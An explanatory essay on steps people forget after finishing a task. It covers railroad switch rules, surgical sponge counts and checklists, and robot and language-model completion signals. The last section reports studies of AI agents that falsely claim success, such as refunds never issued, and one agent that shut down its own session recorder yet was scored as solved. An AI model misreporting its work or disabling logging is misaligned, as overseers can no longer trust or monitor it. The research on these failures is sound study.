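The agency credits this advisory with a lull in accidents of this type that lasted nearly six months, from January 12 to July 6, 2005. The accidents then increased sharply, with three serious ones in 28 days in August and September. The advisory may have made people more careful for a while before its effect wore off. But a lull after a cluster of accidents can also happen by chance, so this one is weak evidence that the advisory worked.

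In October 2005, the agency replaced its advice with an emergency order that made the forms and the dispatcher reports compulsory. The order also required crews to hold a briefing before starting work, whenever the plan changed, and after finishing. The *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules* (2005) applied to 685 railroads and about 100,000 employees. Anyone who broke it could be fined up to $27,000.

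The NTSB doubted that most of this would help. Two railroads had already required crews to report switch positions, and both later had an accident of this kind. One happened in California two days after Graniteville, less than three months after the railroad adopted its rule. Some railroads also made conductors write down each signal they passed, but the board had investigated accidents in which crews filled in the form and still missed the signal.

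The board objected that reporting can only pass on what a person believes. A conversation about switches might have made the brakeman realize what he had missed, but he might equally have repeated that everything was in order, since he believed it was. Further instruction seemed no more promising, because anyone qualified to operate a switch already knows that it has to be set back afterward. In the spaceship game experiments, too, retraining had no detectable benefit.

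The board pointed out that railroad workers already know a forgotten switch can kill their colleagues, and that the $27,000 fine is unlikely to motivate them more than that. It also feared that the fine could do harm. A worker who remembers the switch after leaving should call the dispatcher at once, but one who is afraid of a fine may quietly go back to fix it. The board linked such an attempt to one of the September accidents, at Shepherd, Texas, where a train hit a standing train and one person died.

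The board did welcome two parts of the order, the briefing after work and a requirement that whoever moves a main-line switch tell the engineer its position. The Graniteville crew hadn't held a full briefing, and the board thought one might have prevented the accident. This is plausible because at a briefing the crew discuss the switch while they are still close enough to check it and before anyone has released the track.

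NTSB's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192* also recommends an automatic device at each such switch that would capture workers' attention by day or night, without depending on conversation. One idea was a bright flashing light. Another was a device that would detect when a worker walked away from a switch in the wrong position, message their pager or phone, and alert the dispatcher if they didn't respond. That would be a just-in-time cue that would reach even a worker who was certain of having finished. The light might also warn the next train in time to slow down.

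The agency's permanent rule took effect in April 2008 and relied on instruction, communication and testing. The agency dropped the switch position form, which it considered redundant for enforcement because the rule itself required crews to communicate. All crew members had to confirm aloud the position of any main-line switch they had used before leaving it. The employee who released the track also had to report the positions of the switches there to the dispatcher, who had to repeat the report back.

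The rule didn't require a report on switches further away. The agency reasoned that without a form, people would struggle to remember a distant switch, would tend to assume they had left it correctly, and would have little chance to check. The distinction is sensible because people asked about a nearby switch can go and look at it, while their answer about a distant one would mostly reflect how confident they are.

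The agency had good reason to regulate, because accidents caused by mishandling switches and other equipment rose from 370 in 1997 to 640 in 2004. The agency called this a 42 percent increase, but it works out to 73 percent. Wrongly set switches were the leading cause of the human-error accidents it tracked in 2004, accounting for more than 16 percent of them.

It is harder to tell whether the rule worked. Crews still leave switches in the wrong position. In a 2016 accident at Marysville, Ohio, investigated by the Federal Railroad Administration, the crew of an industrial railway failed to reset a main-line switch, and two people on the next train needed hospital treatment. Only comparable counts from before and after 2008 could show whether the rule has made such errors rarer.

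A collision at Cayce, South Carolina, on February 4, 2018, is more informative because the freight crew reported the switch's position as required, but the report was wrong. According to *Human error, inattention to safety risks led to 2018 'Silver Star' crash* in Trains, the freight conductor told the engineer that he had set the switch back to the main line, and the engineer told the dispatcher. The switch was still set for the side track, so an Amtrak train turned onto that track and hit the freight train head-on at more than 50 miles per hour, killing two Amtrak crew members.

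This is what the NTSB had feared in 2005. The report went through three people, but the engineer and the dispatcher both relied on the conductor's word. The railroad, CSX, had also suspended the signals on that stretch of line. Signals sense the switch's position directly, whatever the conductor believes. The NTSB mainly blamed CSX for running trains without them, because they would have provided another way to detect a wrongly set switch.

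Switches can be left in the wrong position through lack of training as well as forgetfulness. NTSB's *CSX Transportation Head-on Train Collision* describes a 2024 collision that followed an attempt to reset a switch. The conductor probably moved the lever once, which is enough for an ordinary manual switch. But this one could also run on power, and he didn't remember ever learning to use that type. Training could have prevented this accident, although it would have done little to help the brakeman at Graniteville.

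Safety measures can also create last steps. In one case on the BNSF railroad, a car inspector set a switch to keep trains away from a track where people were working, and didn't set it back when the workers no longer needed protection. A conductor was later seriously hurt. The NTSB identified the practice of riding on a railcar as the immediate failure, but the forgotten switch was part of the chain of events.

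### Asking for the next job

In a 2015 experiment published in *Human Factors*, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a reminder that needed no new equipment. They had 28 undergraduates put together and take apart trains in a simulator that railroads use for training. The post-completion step was to report the position of the track switches aloud after each job.

In one session, each student worked in the usual way, receiving the instructions for all their jobs in a stack at the start. In another, they received one job at a time and had to call out for the next. The researchers expected this call to remind the students of the other call they had to make.

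Students forgot to report the switches after 69 percent of jobs in the usual arrangement and 24 percent when they had to ask for the next job. That is a reduction of 65 percent, and every student tried both arrangements, so differences between students can't explain it. The order may have mattered:

| Order of sessions | Forgot when asking for each job | Forgot with all jobs at the start |
|---|---|---|
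| Asking for each job came first | 7% | 66% |
| Asking for each job came second | 42% | 72% |

The reminder appears to have worked better on students who weren't yet in the habit of leaving out the report, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Forgetting 69 percent of the time is a high rate for people who understand a task and aren't being interrupted. The researchers required students to report the switches only once during training. In the usual arrangement, seven students never forgot, but the other 21 forgot 92 percent of the time. By Byrne and Bovair's reasoning, someone who nearly always misses a step may never have properly learned it. Some students may therefore have learned from the call for the next job that reports mattered, while others were reminded of something they already knew.

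The students also only had to speak, and no train would crash if they didn't. In a real train yard, forgetting to report a switch is a different error from forgetting to move it, though a missing report can leave the next crew unaware of how the switch is set.

The researchers considered a stricter design in which the yardmaster would refuse to assign a crew another job until they had reported their switches. They rejected it because the yardmaster could forget to ask. This is a fair concern about a busy person, but software that assigned the jobs would not have the same weakness.

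Both designs work only if there is a next job. The researchers acknowledge that asking for the next job can't remind a conductor about the last switch of a shift. The Graniteville crew were at the end of their shift, so this reminder would not have helped them.

### Leaving before the harm occurs

A customer who leaves a card in a cash machine notices, at the latest, the next time they want to pay for something. The brakeman at Graniteville had been gone for hours when the train arrived, and in that time he had no sign that the switch was wrong. The worker who closed the door plug may have been on another job, or at home, when the aircraft took off with passengers.

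Like pilots who answer a checklist without looking, mechanics can leave out a part more than once without finding out, and still seem to have a perfect record. Managers who judge workers by their accidents will learn very little, because whether an omission hurts anyone depends on what happens afterward.

One way to provide the missing feedback is to collect reports of omissions that did no harm. In March 2005, the Federal Railroad Administration agreed with unions and railroads to develop trial schemes in which workers could report such "close calls" confidentially and without punishment. The agency believed that similar schemes had helped to reduce accidents substantially in other industries, including aviation. By 2008, the railroad project had not produced enough data to use in writing the rule.

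Under such a scheme, a worker who remembers on the drive home that they left a switch open would at least have a reason to report it, rather than keep quiet to avoid a fine. But people can report only the omissions they notice, and the brakeman went home believing he had reset the switch.

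## Sponge counts and checklists in the operating room

Like the brakeman at Graniteville, a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient can go home sure that the job was finished properly. Surgical sponges are gauze pads that soak up blood, and a soaked one is hard to tell from the tissue around it. In *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery*, Gawande, Studdert and colleagues (2003) studied 54 patients who had a sponge or instrument left inside them. About two-thirds of the cases involved a sponge. Only three patients learned of the object by the day after surgery. Half didn't find out for at least three weeks, and one didn't find out for six and a half years. Thirty-seven needed another operation to remove the object, and one died.

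Removing the sponges resembles a post-completion step, because the surgeon has already made the repair and the sponges are left over from the work. Closing the wound then hides any left inside, much as a panel hides a missing nut on an aircraft. The match to a post-completion step isn't exact, because the surgeon still has to close the wound, which is also part of the job.

### Counting in and counting out

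Operating room nurses guard against leaving sponges and instruments inside patients by counting them. Under long-standing US nursing standards, they count the sponges once before the operation and twice at the end, and the instruments whenever the surgeon opens a body cavity. The sponges have to be visible on an X-ray. If something is missing, the team has to search the wound by hand or take an X-ray.

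A short count shows that a sponge is missing, so nobody has to remember where each one went. But the count is only indirect evidence about the patient, because the nurse counts the sponges outside the body. Suppose the team used 20 sponges and one is still in the abdomen. If the nurse counts one of the other 19 twice, the total is 20 and the surgeon closes the wound. The same thing happens if a pack held an extra sponge and nobody noticed at the start.

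Nurses had counted in 36 of the 54 operations. The records gave the results of 34 of these counts, and staff had believed 30 (88 percent) were correct. Gawande and colleagues also looked at 235 patients who had the same types of operation with nothing left behind. Staff had believed 92 percent of the counts for those patients were correct, so a "correct" count barely distinguished patients with an object inside them from patients without one.

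This doesn't prove that counting fails, because when a count comes up short and the team finds the sponge, the patient never becomes a case in a study like this one. Most of the remaining cases would have a falsely correct count even if counting caught nearly every sponge. Accident reports make cockpit checklists look worse than they are for the same reason. The other four counts are more worrying, because the numbers apparently didn't match and the object stayed in the patient anyway.

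For *The frequency and significance of discrepancies in the surgical count* (2008), trained doctors watched 148 planned operations to see how counting worked in practice. O'Reilly (2008), in *Sponges, surgical instruments miscounted in 13% of surgeries*, reports that the counts failed to match in 13 percent of operations and puts the rate of retained objects at about one in 5,000. These figures imply about 650 operations with a mismatch for every operation that leaves something in the patient. In some of the 650, the count may have prevented a retained sponge. But many must be miscounts or items that turn up elsewhere, and a nurse who has seen dozens of those may take the next mismatch less seriously.

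In the Massachusetts cases, staff never counted sponges after stitching tears or surgical cuts from childbirth, and they left a sponge behind in 11 of these repairs. They probably hadn't forgotten, because counting doesn't seem to have been part of that job. Like the cook who never planned to turn off the gas, they needed a rule requiring the step more than a reminder to do it.

### Emergencies and changes of plan

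Emergencies made up 33 percent of the operations that left something inside the patient, but only 7 percent of the comparison group. After adjusting for other factors, Gawande and colleagues estimated that the risk was about nine times as high in an emergency, and four times as high when the surgeon had to change the plan partway through. Heavier patients were also at greater risk, probably because their bodies have more room for a sponge to get lost.

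These estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for emergencies is 2.4 to 32 times the risk. But neither the length of the operation nor the time of day made a significant difference, so disorder seems to matter more than tiredness. *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* (Hariharan and Lobo, 2013) reviewed studies from 2000 to 2012 and listed the same three risk factors, although that period includes the Massachusetts study.

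Teams also skipped the count more often in emergencies, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of skipping it from the effect of the emergency. Their adjusted estimate of counting's effect ranged from cutting the risk by 97 percent to multiplying it by 14, which is too wide to be useful.

The rate of retained objects is also hard to estimate. At the Massachusetts hospitals with complete data, it was between one in 8,801 and one in 18,760 inpatient operations. These figures are almost certainly too low, because the researchers found their cases through malpractice claims and incident reports. They also had to divide by all inpatient operations, including many keyhole procedures that are unlikely to leave anything behind.

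More recent figures from individual hospitals are higher, but they count different things. *Incidence and risk factors for nursing‐related intraoperative incidents* covers 37,267 operations at a Japanese hospital between April 2018 and March 2023. Staff reported 85 lost or retained items, about one in 440 operations, but 10 of these were tissue specimens, and others may have been found outside the patient. *Addressing the important error of missing surgical items in an operated patient* (Susmallian, Barnea and colleagues, 2022) reports 154 missing items in 559,910 operations at an Israeli center, or about one in 3,600. The gap between the two hospitals may reflect what staff chose to report as much as how careful they were.

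### Checking the patient instead of the numbers

Two kinds of tagged sponge address different weaknesses of counting by hand. A barcoded sponge has its own code, which a nurse scans before and after use. The computer can reject a second scan of the same sponge, which would prevent the double count in the example above. But it still tracks only the sponges outside the patient, and someone has to scan every one.

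A radio-tagged sponge contains a small chip, and a nurse passes a detector over the patient before the surgeon closes the wound. The detector can find a sponge even when the count was wrong, but it won't find an untagged clamp or needle, and about 31 percent of the Massachusetts cases involved instruments. Using the detector is also one more step at the end of the job that somebody can forget.

A trial would have to be very large to show that either system reduces the number of sponges left in patients. If surgical teams counting by hand leave something behind in one operation in 5,000, researchers would need roughly 235,000 operations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. A smaller trial can compare how many miscounts each method catches, but that is weaker evidence that patients are safer.

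An X-ray at the end of the operation is also independent of the count. Gawande and colleagues estimated that hospitals would have to take about 300 X-rays in high-risk operations to find one retained object. At $100 each, these would cost $30,000, while compensation and legal costs averaged $52,581 per claim in their study. The X-rays look worthwhile on these figures even before counting the harm to patients, but the researchers acknowledged that nobody had tested the estimate.

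### Three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical safety checklist in 2008 that covers much more than sponges. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud during three pauses. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, list the items, some of which check for omitted steps while others get people to share information:

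| Pause | When | Steps someone may have left out | Information to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Before anesthesia | Marking the place to operate; attaching a working pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen | Allergies; risk of heavy bleeding |
| Time-out | Before the first cut | Giving antibiotics within the past hour; displaying scans | Names and roles; expected difficulties |
| Sign-out | Before the patient leaves the room | Counting sponges, needles and instruments; labeling specimens | Equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

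Forgetting antibiotics is a failure to prepare, like forgetting to set an aircraft's flaps. Sign-out is the checklist pause that covers steps at the end of the operation. The nurse confirms that the counts are complete, which should catch a forgotten count but not a wrong one. Sign-out can also happen after the surgeon has closed the wound, when a missing sponge may mean reopening it.

### Three studies of the checklist

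Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital recorded what happened to several hundred patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then did the same for several hundred more patients. Before introducing the checklist, each hospital's study leader also learned where care had fallen short for the first group.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design at two Norwegian hospitals. They drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, three to four weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the checklist, and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

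Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after they adopted one. Most of the hospitals used a Canadian version rather than the WHO's.

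| Study | Operations without and with the checklist | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0% (full use only) |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |

In the eight-hospital study, the falls in deaths and complications were both statistically significant. In Norway, only the fall in complications was significant. In Ontario, neither fall was significant.

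Haugen and colleagues' headline complication rate for Norway, 11.5 percent, covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. The rate for all 3,083 operations, 12.4 percent, is fairer because teams may skip the checklist when an operation is already going badly.

From the two figures, the complication rate for the 820 operations in which the team used only part of the checklist or none of it works out to about 15 percent, still well below the original 19.9 percent. Either using part of the checklist brings part of the benefit, or complications were also falling for other reasons.

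A change in the mix of patients could be one such reason. Orthopedic operations rose from 33 to 55 percent of the total, and the odds of a complication were about eight times as high in heart and chest surgery as in orthopedic surgery. The researchers adjusted for this and other differences and still found the odds nearly twice as high without the checklist. However, they didn't calculate how much patients within the same specialty resembled each other. With only five specialties, the true uncertainty is probably larger than their published range of 1.59 to 2.40.

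### Ticked but not done

Ontario's result is easier to explain if many teams ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. Its hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, doubted such figures, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* took its title from his doubts.

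Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video recordings of 45 gynecological operations at a Danish hospital with the patients' electronic records. On average, the nurses had ticked 89 percent of the checklist items, but the teams had spoken only 47 percent of them aloud at the right time. The records showed a sign-out in 93 percent of operations, but it took place in only 80 percent, so staff recorded at least six sign-outs that never happened.

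The researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud, so a nurse's silent check of the patient's wristband did not count. Some of the missing 53 percent were therefore steps that staff took silently. But the checklist is meant to be spoken so that colleagues can notice a wrong answer. The usual time-out took about 40 seconds for eight items, and the usual sign-out was just as short. Staff had agreed to be filmed, which may have made them more careful than usual.

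Observers in a study summarized by PSNet (2016), a US patient safety website, found an even lower rate. Teams carried out the checklist as intended in only 3 percent of operations, though a team could presumably fail this strict standard by missing one item. Teams completed more of the checklist when their surgeons supported it.

In Copenhagen, every team did the sign-in and the time-out, but one team in five skipped the sign-out. An audit of 23 operations, *Surgical safety checklist compliance*, found a similar pattern. Teams performed the sign-in in 65 percent, the time-out in 61 percent and the sign-out in 35 percent, and never read the sign-out aloud.

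The research on post-completion errors would predict this. By sign-out the operation is over, no later step depends on the checklist, and people are thinking about the next patient. Before the first cut, by contrast, the surgeon can't proceed until the team has paused. But neither study shows that people forgot the sign-out, and some may have skipped it deliberately because it seemed pointless. In Copenhagen, the teams that held a sign-out covered 57 percent of its items, more than at either of the earlier pauses.

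After training, staff in the small audit performed the sign-out in 14 of 16 operations. This looks better than the results of retraining in the laboratory, but the hospital staff may never have learned to do a sign-out before. They may also have taken more care because they expected another audit.

Emergency teams may be the least likely to use the checklist, although their patients are at the highest risk of a retained object. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical center in Nepal, found that staff left the checklist blank for 38 percent of emergency operations.

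### Why the results disagree

Poor use of the checklist can't be the whole explanation, because use was also incomplete in the successful studies. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures, including the sponge count and antibiotics. Teams completed all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57 percent afterward. At the hospital where complications fell most, no patient received all six in either period.

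Before-and-after comparisons may also have exaggerated the benefit, because people often work better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The eight hospitals had volunteered for a closely watched international project, while most of Ontario's hospitals had not. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room. This is some evidence against a Hawthorne effect, but teams knew about the study even when nobody was watching.

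Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish it. Urbach and colleagues found that complications fell significantly at six of their 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. If only the six that improved had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

A 2024 review of 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, shows that study designs have improved little. None of the studies was a randomized trial. Five compared hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, and the rest followed groups of patients over time. Pooling such studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the biases they share.

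The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations, so it would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths. But its results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. A 20 percent reduction would have saved about 150 lives in the three months after the hospitals adopted the checklist. The study therefore rules out an effect as large as the one seen in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile.

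For complications, the Ontario range runs from a 10 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which is much harder to reconcile with the Norwegian result. Some of the difference may come from how researchers found the complications. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts, so the study may have missed a change. Three-fifths of Ontario's patients also went home the same day, and about a fifth had eye surgery, so many had little risk to reduce.

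Hospitals with weaker care may gain more from checklists. In the eight-hospital study, one hospital's complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. It treated only 9 percent of the patients but accounted for more than a third of the total fall. The overall result remained significant when the researchers left out any one hospital, including this one. A review of 25 studies, summarized by PSNet, found that complications fell where resources were scarce but found no clear benefit in developed countries. The Norwegian trial is an exception.

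### Training the team

Supporters of the checklist often blame the way Ontario introduced it. According to The Hospitalist, Atul Gawande told a conference that teams with training and institutional support had cut deaths by at least 10 percent, while simply ordering hospitals to use the checklist had changed nothing. Gawande helped create the checklist, so he is not neutral, but some evidence supports him.

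In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a program that introduced the checklist as a way to improve teamwork. Infection Control Today reported that their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013. At the state's other 44 hospitals, it rose from 3.5 to 3.71 percent. Comparing the two groups is a better test than a before-and-after comparison alone. However, hospitals that finish a long program probably differ from those that don't start or that drop out, and good management could explain both the completed program and the falling death rate.

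Ninety-seven of the 101 Ontario hospitals used a special intervention or educational program when they introduced the checklist. Nobody required formal team training, and the programs probably varied in quality, but "mandate only" is too harsh a description of the rollout.

The Norwegian researchers also surveyed staff about safety in the operating room. They didn't find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, although teams felt better able to handle complex situations with the checklist. Complications fell without a measurable change in culture, but better teamwork may still have helped, since a survey of attitudes can miss changes in what people do.

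Few studies can settle the matter, because few record what teams did during the pauses. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, reports that there is little research on how teams complete the checklist. A study that records only whether a form was complete can't show whether the team stopped and checked or just recited the answers, as Flight 1141's first officer did.

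### The checklist and what came with it

All three studies measured the effect of introducing a checklist into hospitals, not the effect of the checklist alone. In the eight-hospital study, the introduction also involved feedback on earlier failings, training and a local leader. If these measures worked together, hospitals have good reason to copy all of them, but they can't assume that the printed list alone would have the same effect.

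Retained objects are also too rare to have affected these results. They occur in one in 5,000 operations, so if the checklist prevented all of them, complications would fall by 0.02 percentage points. In the eight-hospital study, complications fell by 4 points, 200 times as much. So neither that fall nor Ontario's disappointing result is evidence of whether the sign-out prevents retained sponges.

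Much of the benefit in the eight hospitals probably came from antibiotics. The share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 6.2 to 3.4 percent. The checklist encouraged staff to give the drugs in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common, and three hospitals had to change where they gave them. This changed the design of the work by moving a step to the place where the team checks it. Hospitals could make this change without a checklist, and those that adopt only the checklist might gain much less.

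The studies are more informative about whether a checklist gets a particular step done. Across the eight hospitals, teams completed the sponge count in 85 percent of operations before the checklist and 95 percent afterward. Nearly all of the increase came from one hospital, where the rate went from zero to 92 percent. Forgetting can't explain a rate of zero, so the checklist must have added a step that wasn't part of those teams' routine.

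Six of the other hospitals were already counting in at least 97 percent of operations, so they had almost no room to improve. The eighth is the closest to a test of whether a checklist helps people who do a step some of the time but not always. Its teams counted in 61 percent of operations before the checklist and still only 70 percent afterward.

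## How a robot planner decides it has finished

A robot stops when it gets a completion signal, which is whatever its designers use to end a task. If it leaves a burner on, that may be because turning it off was never part of the task, not because the robot forgot, much as the surgical teams that had never counted sponges hadn't forgotten to count them.

The type of signal affects what the robot stops doing and what could start it again:

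| System | Completion signal | What stops | What could restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based planner | A predicted state meets every goal condition | Planning stops before the robot moves, and acting stops after the plan's last step | A new goal, or a monitor that finds a goal condition false |
| Language model | The model outputs "done" | The model gets no more images and chooses no more actions | A new message, or a failed check by another program |
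| Learned policy | A timer runs out or a success detector fires | The policy's movements | A higher-level planner that looks again and gives a new command |
| Reinforcement learning | The training program registers success | The whole training episode | The next episode, with the scene reset |

These types overlap. Reinforcement learning is a way to train a policy, and in many robots a language model chooses the steps while a learned policy carries them out.

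### Making tea with a search planner

A search-based planner uses a simplified model of the world. The model lists facts, such as whether the burner is on, and actions, each with the facts it requires and changes. The planner tries sequences of actions in this model until one leads to a state where every goal condition is true.

Suppose a robot has an empty kettle, a gas stove and a cup with a tea bag in it, and its goal is "tea poured." The shortest plan has five steps:

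1. Fill the kettle.
2. Put it on the burner.
3. Turn on the burner.
4. Wait for the water to boil.
5. Pour the water into the cup.

If every step costs 1, this plan costs 5. Turning off the burner would raise the cost to 6 without helping to reach the goal, so a planner that minimizes cost always leaves it out. The risk of fire doesn't affect the choice, because it appears in neither the goal nor the costs.

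Adding "burner off" to the goal makes the planner include a step to turn the burner off. The burner is off at the start, but the robot has to turn it on to boil the water, so the five-step plan now ends in a state that fails the goal test. The shortest plan that passes has six steps. A designer could also keep the original goal and add a penalty for ending with the burner on. The five-step plan would then total 5 plus the penalty, while the six-step plan would total 6, so the planner would turn off the burner whenever the penalty was more than 1.

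A goal condition describes only the final state, though. The robot can turn off the burner before or after pouring, and both plans cost 6. The planner may therefore return the plan that leaves a bare flame burning while the robot pours.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests for simulated household robots, separates safety conditions from the task's goal and ties each one to an action. For example, turning on the stove triggers the condition that it must later be off again. Other conditions apply before a risky step. A designer could, for instance, require the burner to be off before the robot lifts the kettle.

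Once the planner produces a plan, the robot carries it out and stops after the last step. Some systems add a monitor that restarts planning if something goes wrong. If the cup tips over, "tea poured" becomes false and the robot tries again. But a lit burner doesn't contradict the goal, so the monitor wouldn't react even if the robot's camera showed the flame.

### Language models that stop too soon

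A program sends a language model the instruction, recent camera images and a record of earlier actions, and the model outputs the next action. This repeats until the model outputs "done" or reaches the step limit, usually with no separate test of whether the goal has been met. The program then stops calling the model, so the model receives no information about what happens afterward.

In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models this way on 870 household tasks in two simulators. An episode counted as a success only if the model stopped by itself and the simulated home then met the goal conditions. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 50.5 percent of episodes in one simulator and 35.1 percent in the other.

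Six open-source models failed 4,813 times in total. They stopped too soon in 47.7 percent of these failures and ran out of steps in 30.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra ran out of steps in 58.6 percent of its failures, so stopping too soon wasn't its most common failure.

A model can also reach the goal without recognizing it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored the state of the simulated home separately from the model's closing report. The study ran 20 models through 1,000 short household episodes without telling them whether their actions had worked. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0 percent of its episodes with a false report, Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 24.6 percent.

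Another model, InternVL3.5-38B, more often had the opposite problem. It reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving until it ran out of steps.

In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65 to 88 percent of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress at all, whereas a customer who forgets a card at a cash machine has nearly finished. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had misjudged the scene or were using the report as a default way to end the episode.

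In a further experiment, the models were told when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. This raised Gemini's rate of correctly reported successes by 13 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 0.9. Claude made far fewer false reports but more often ran out of steps without reporting anything. Helping a model act more effectively therefore doesn't necessarily help it judge when to stop.

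Finishing one stage can falsely signal that the whole task is complete. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a language model that had to carry out a scientific study but stopped after four turns, or about 65 seconds, when it had written a hypothesis but run no experiments. It said that it had completed the first stage and was ready for its next instruction. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in such systems, lists "stopping too early" as a distinct error and attributes it to judgments based on partial signs of success.

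### Checking the claim

An outside check can restart a model that has wrongly stopped, or correct it before it stops. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-writing agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76 percent of cases but still completed 72 percent of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. A robot that leaves a burner lit gets no error message from the burner. Outside checks also cover only what somebody thought to test. One agent shut down the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

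False claims can be common when nobody checks them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by customer-service agents that could change records in a database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36 percent) they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as issuing a refund. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked rather than check whether it had.

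False claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks reduce false claims. But only the telecom tasks had such a check, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Asking another language model to review the record worked poorly. Advani scored five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, though newer models may do better. Giving the judges a full description of the task barely helped, because they tended to trust a confident closing message.

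Judging from images may be easier. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a detector that classifies a robot's attempt as a success or failure from ten frames in about a quarter of a second. On 268 attempts by one type of robot, its balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was 95.2 percent. But a detector checks only the outcome it is given, so if the instruction was to pour the tea, even a perfect detector would report success with the burner still on.

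### Policies that run until something stops them

Vision-language-action models are learned policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Many have no output that means "finished," so they keep moving until a timer or a success detector stops them.

A robot that keeps moving after it completes a task can undo its work. In *World-Env*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared policies that the simulator stopped at the moment of success with the same policies running to the time limit. Running to the time limit lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 74.85 to 63.05 percent and that of π0 from 61.1 to 54.9 percent. In one example, the robot put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet as instructed, then kept moving and spoiled the result.

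The remedy was a detector that estimates the probability of success and stops the robot when that probability passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector was right 92.5 percent of the time. At 0.2, it detected every success, but a third of its reports of success were wrong. At 0.8, only a tenth were wrong, but it missed 36 percent of successes.

Designers therefore have good reason to stop a policy as soon as it succeeds. But a detector that stops the robot once the tea is poured also prevents it from turning off the burner afterward. Some tests have the same effect. In *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026), the robot's controller can end an attempt, but the simulator also ends it upon detecting success, even if the controller has not chosen to stop. This would stop a robot that was about to turn off the burner.

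*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) goes further by counting any extra step as an error. It tests whether a planning network can solve grid puzzles and stop immediately after reaching the goal. In a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake, the network stopped at the right moment in 92.5 percent of cases, too early in 1.3 percent and too late in 6.0 percent. By this standard, a robot that poured the tea and then turned off the burner would have stopped too late.

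A robot with a planner above its policy can get another chance. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, studied robots in which a planner gives a short command, a policy carries it out, and control then returns to the planner. The planner looks at the scene again before giving the next command, so a signal that ends one command restarts sensing and planning. They compared three ways of deciding when to return control on tasks that needed several commands:

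| When control returns to the planner | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|
| A success detector judges the command complete | 57.4% |
| An eight-second timer runs out | 52.4% |
| The time the planner predicted runs out | 43.5% |

The detector had access to the simulator's hidden state, so it was more reliable than a detector in a real kitchen would be. Hu and colleagues then added errors to its output. An error rate of 10 percent did no harm, but at higher rates false "completed" signals did much more damage than missed completions, probably because they made the planner move on to the next command too soon. A missed completion usually caused only a short delay, because the detector soon checked again.

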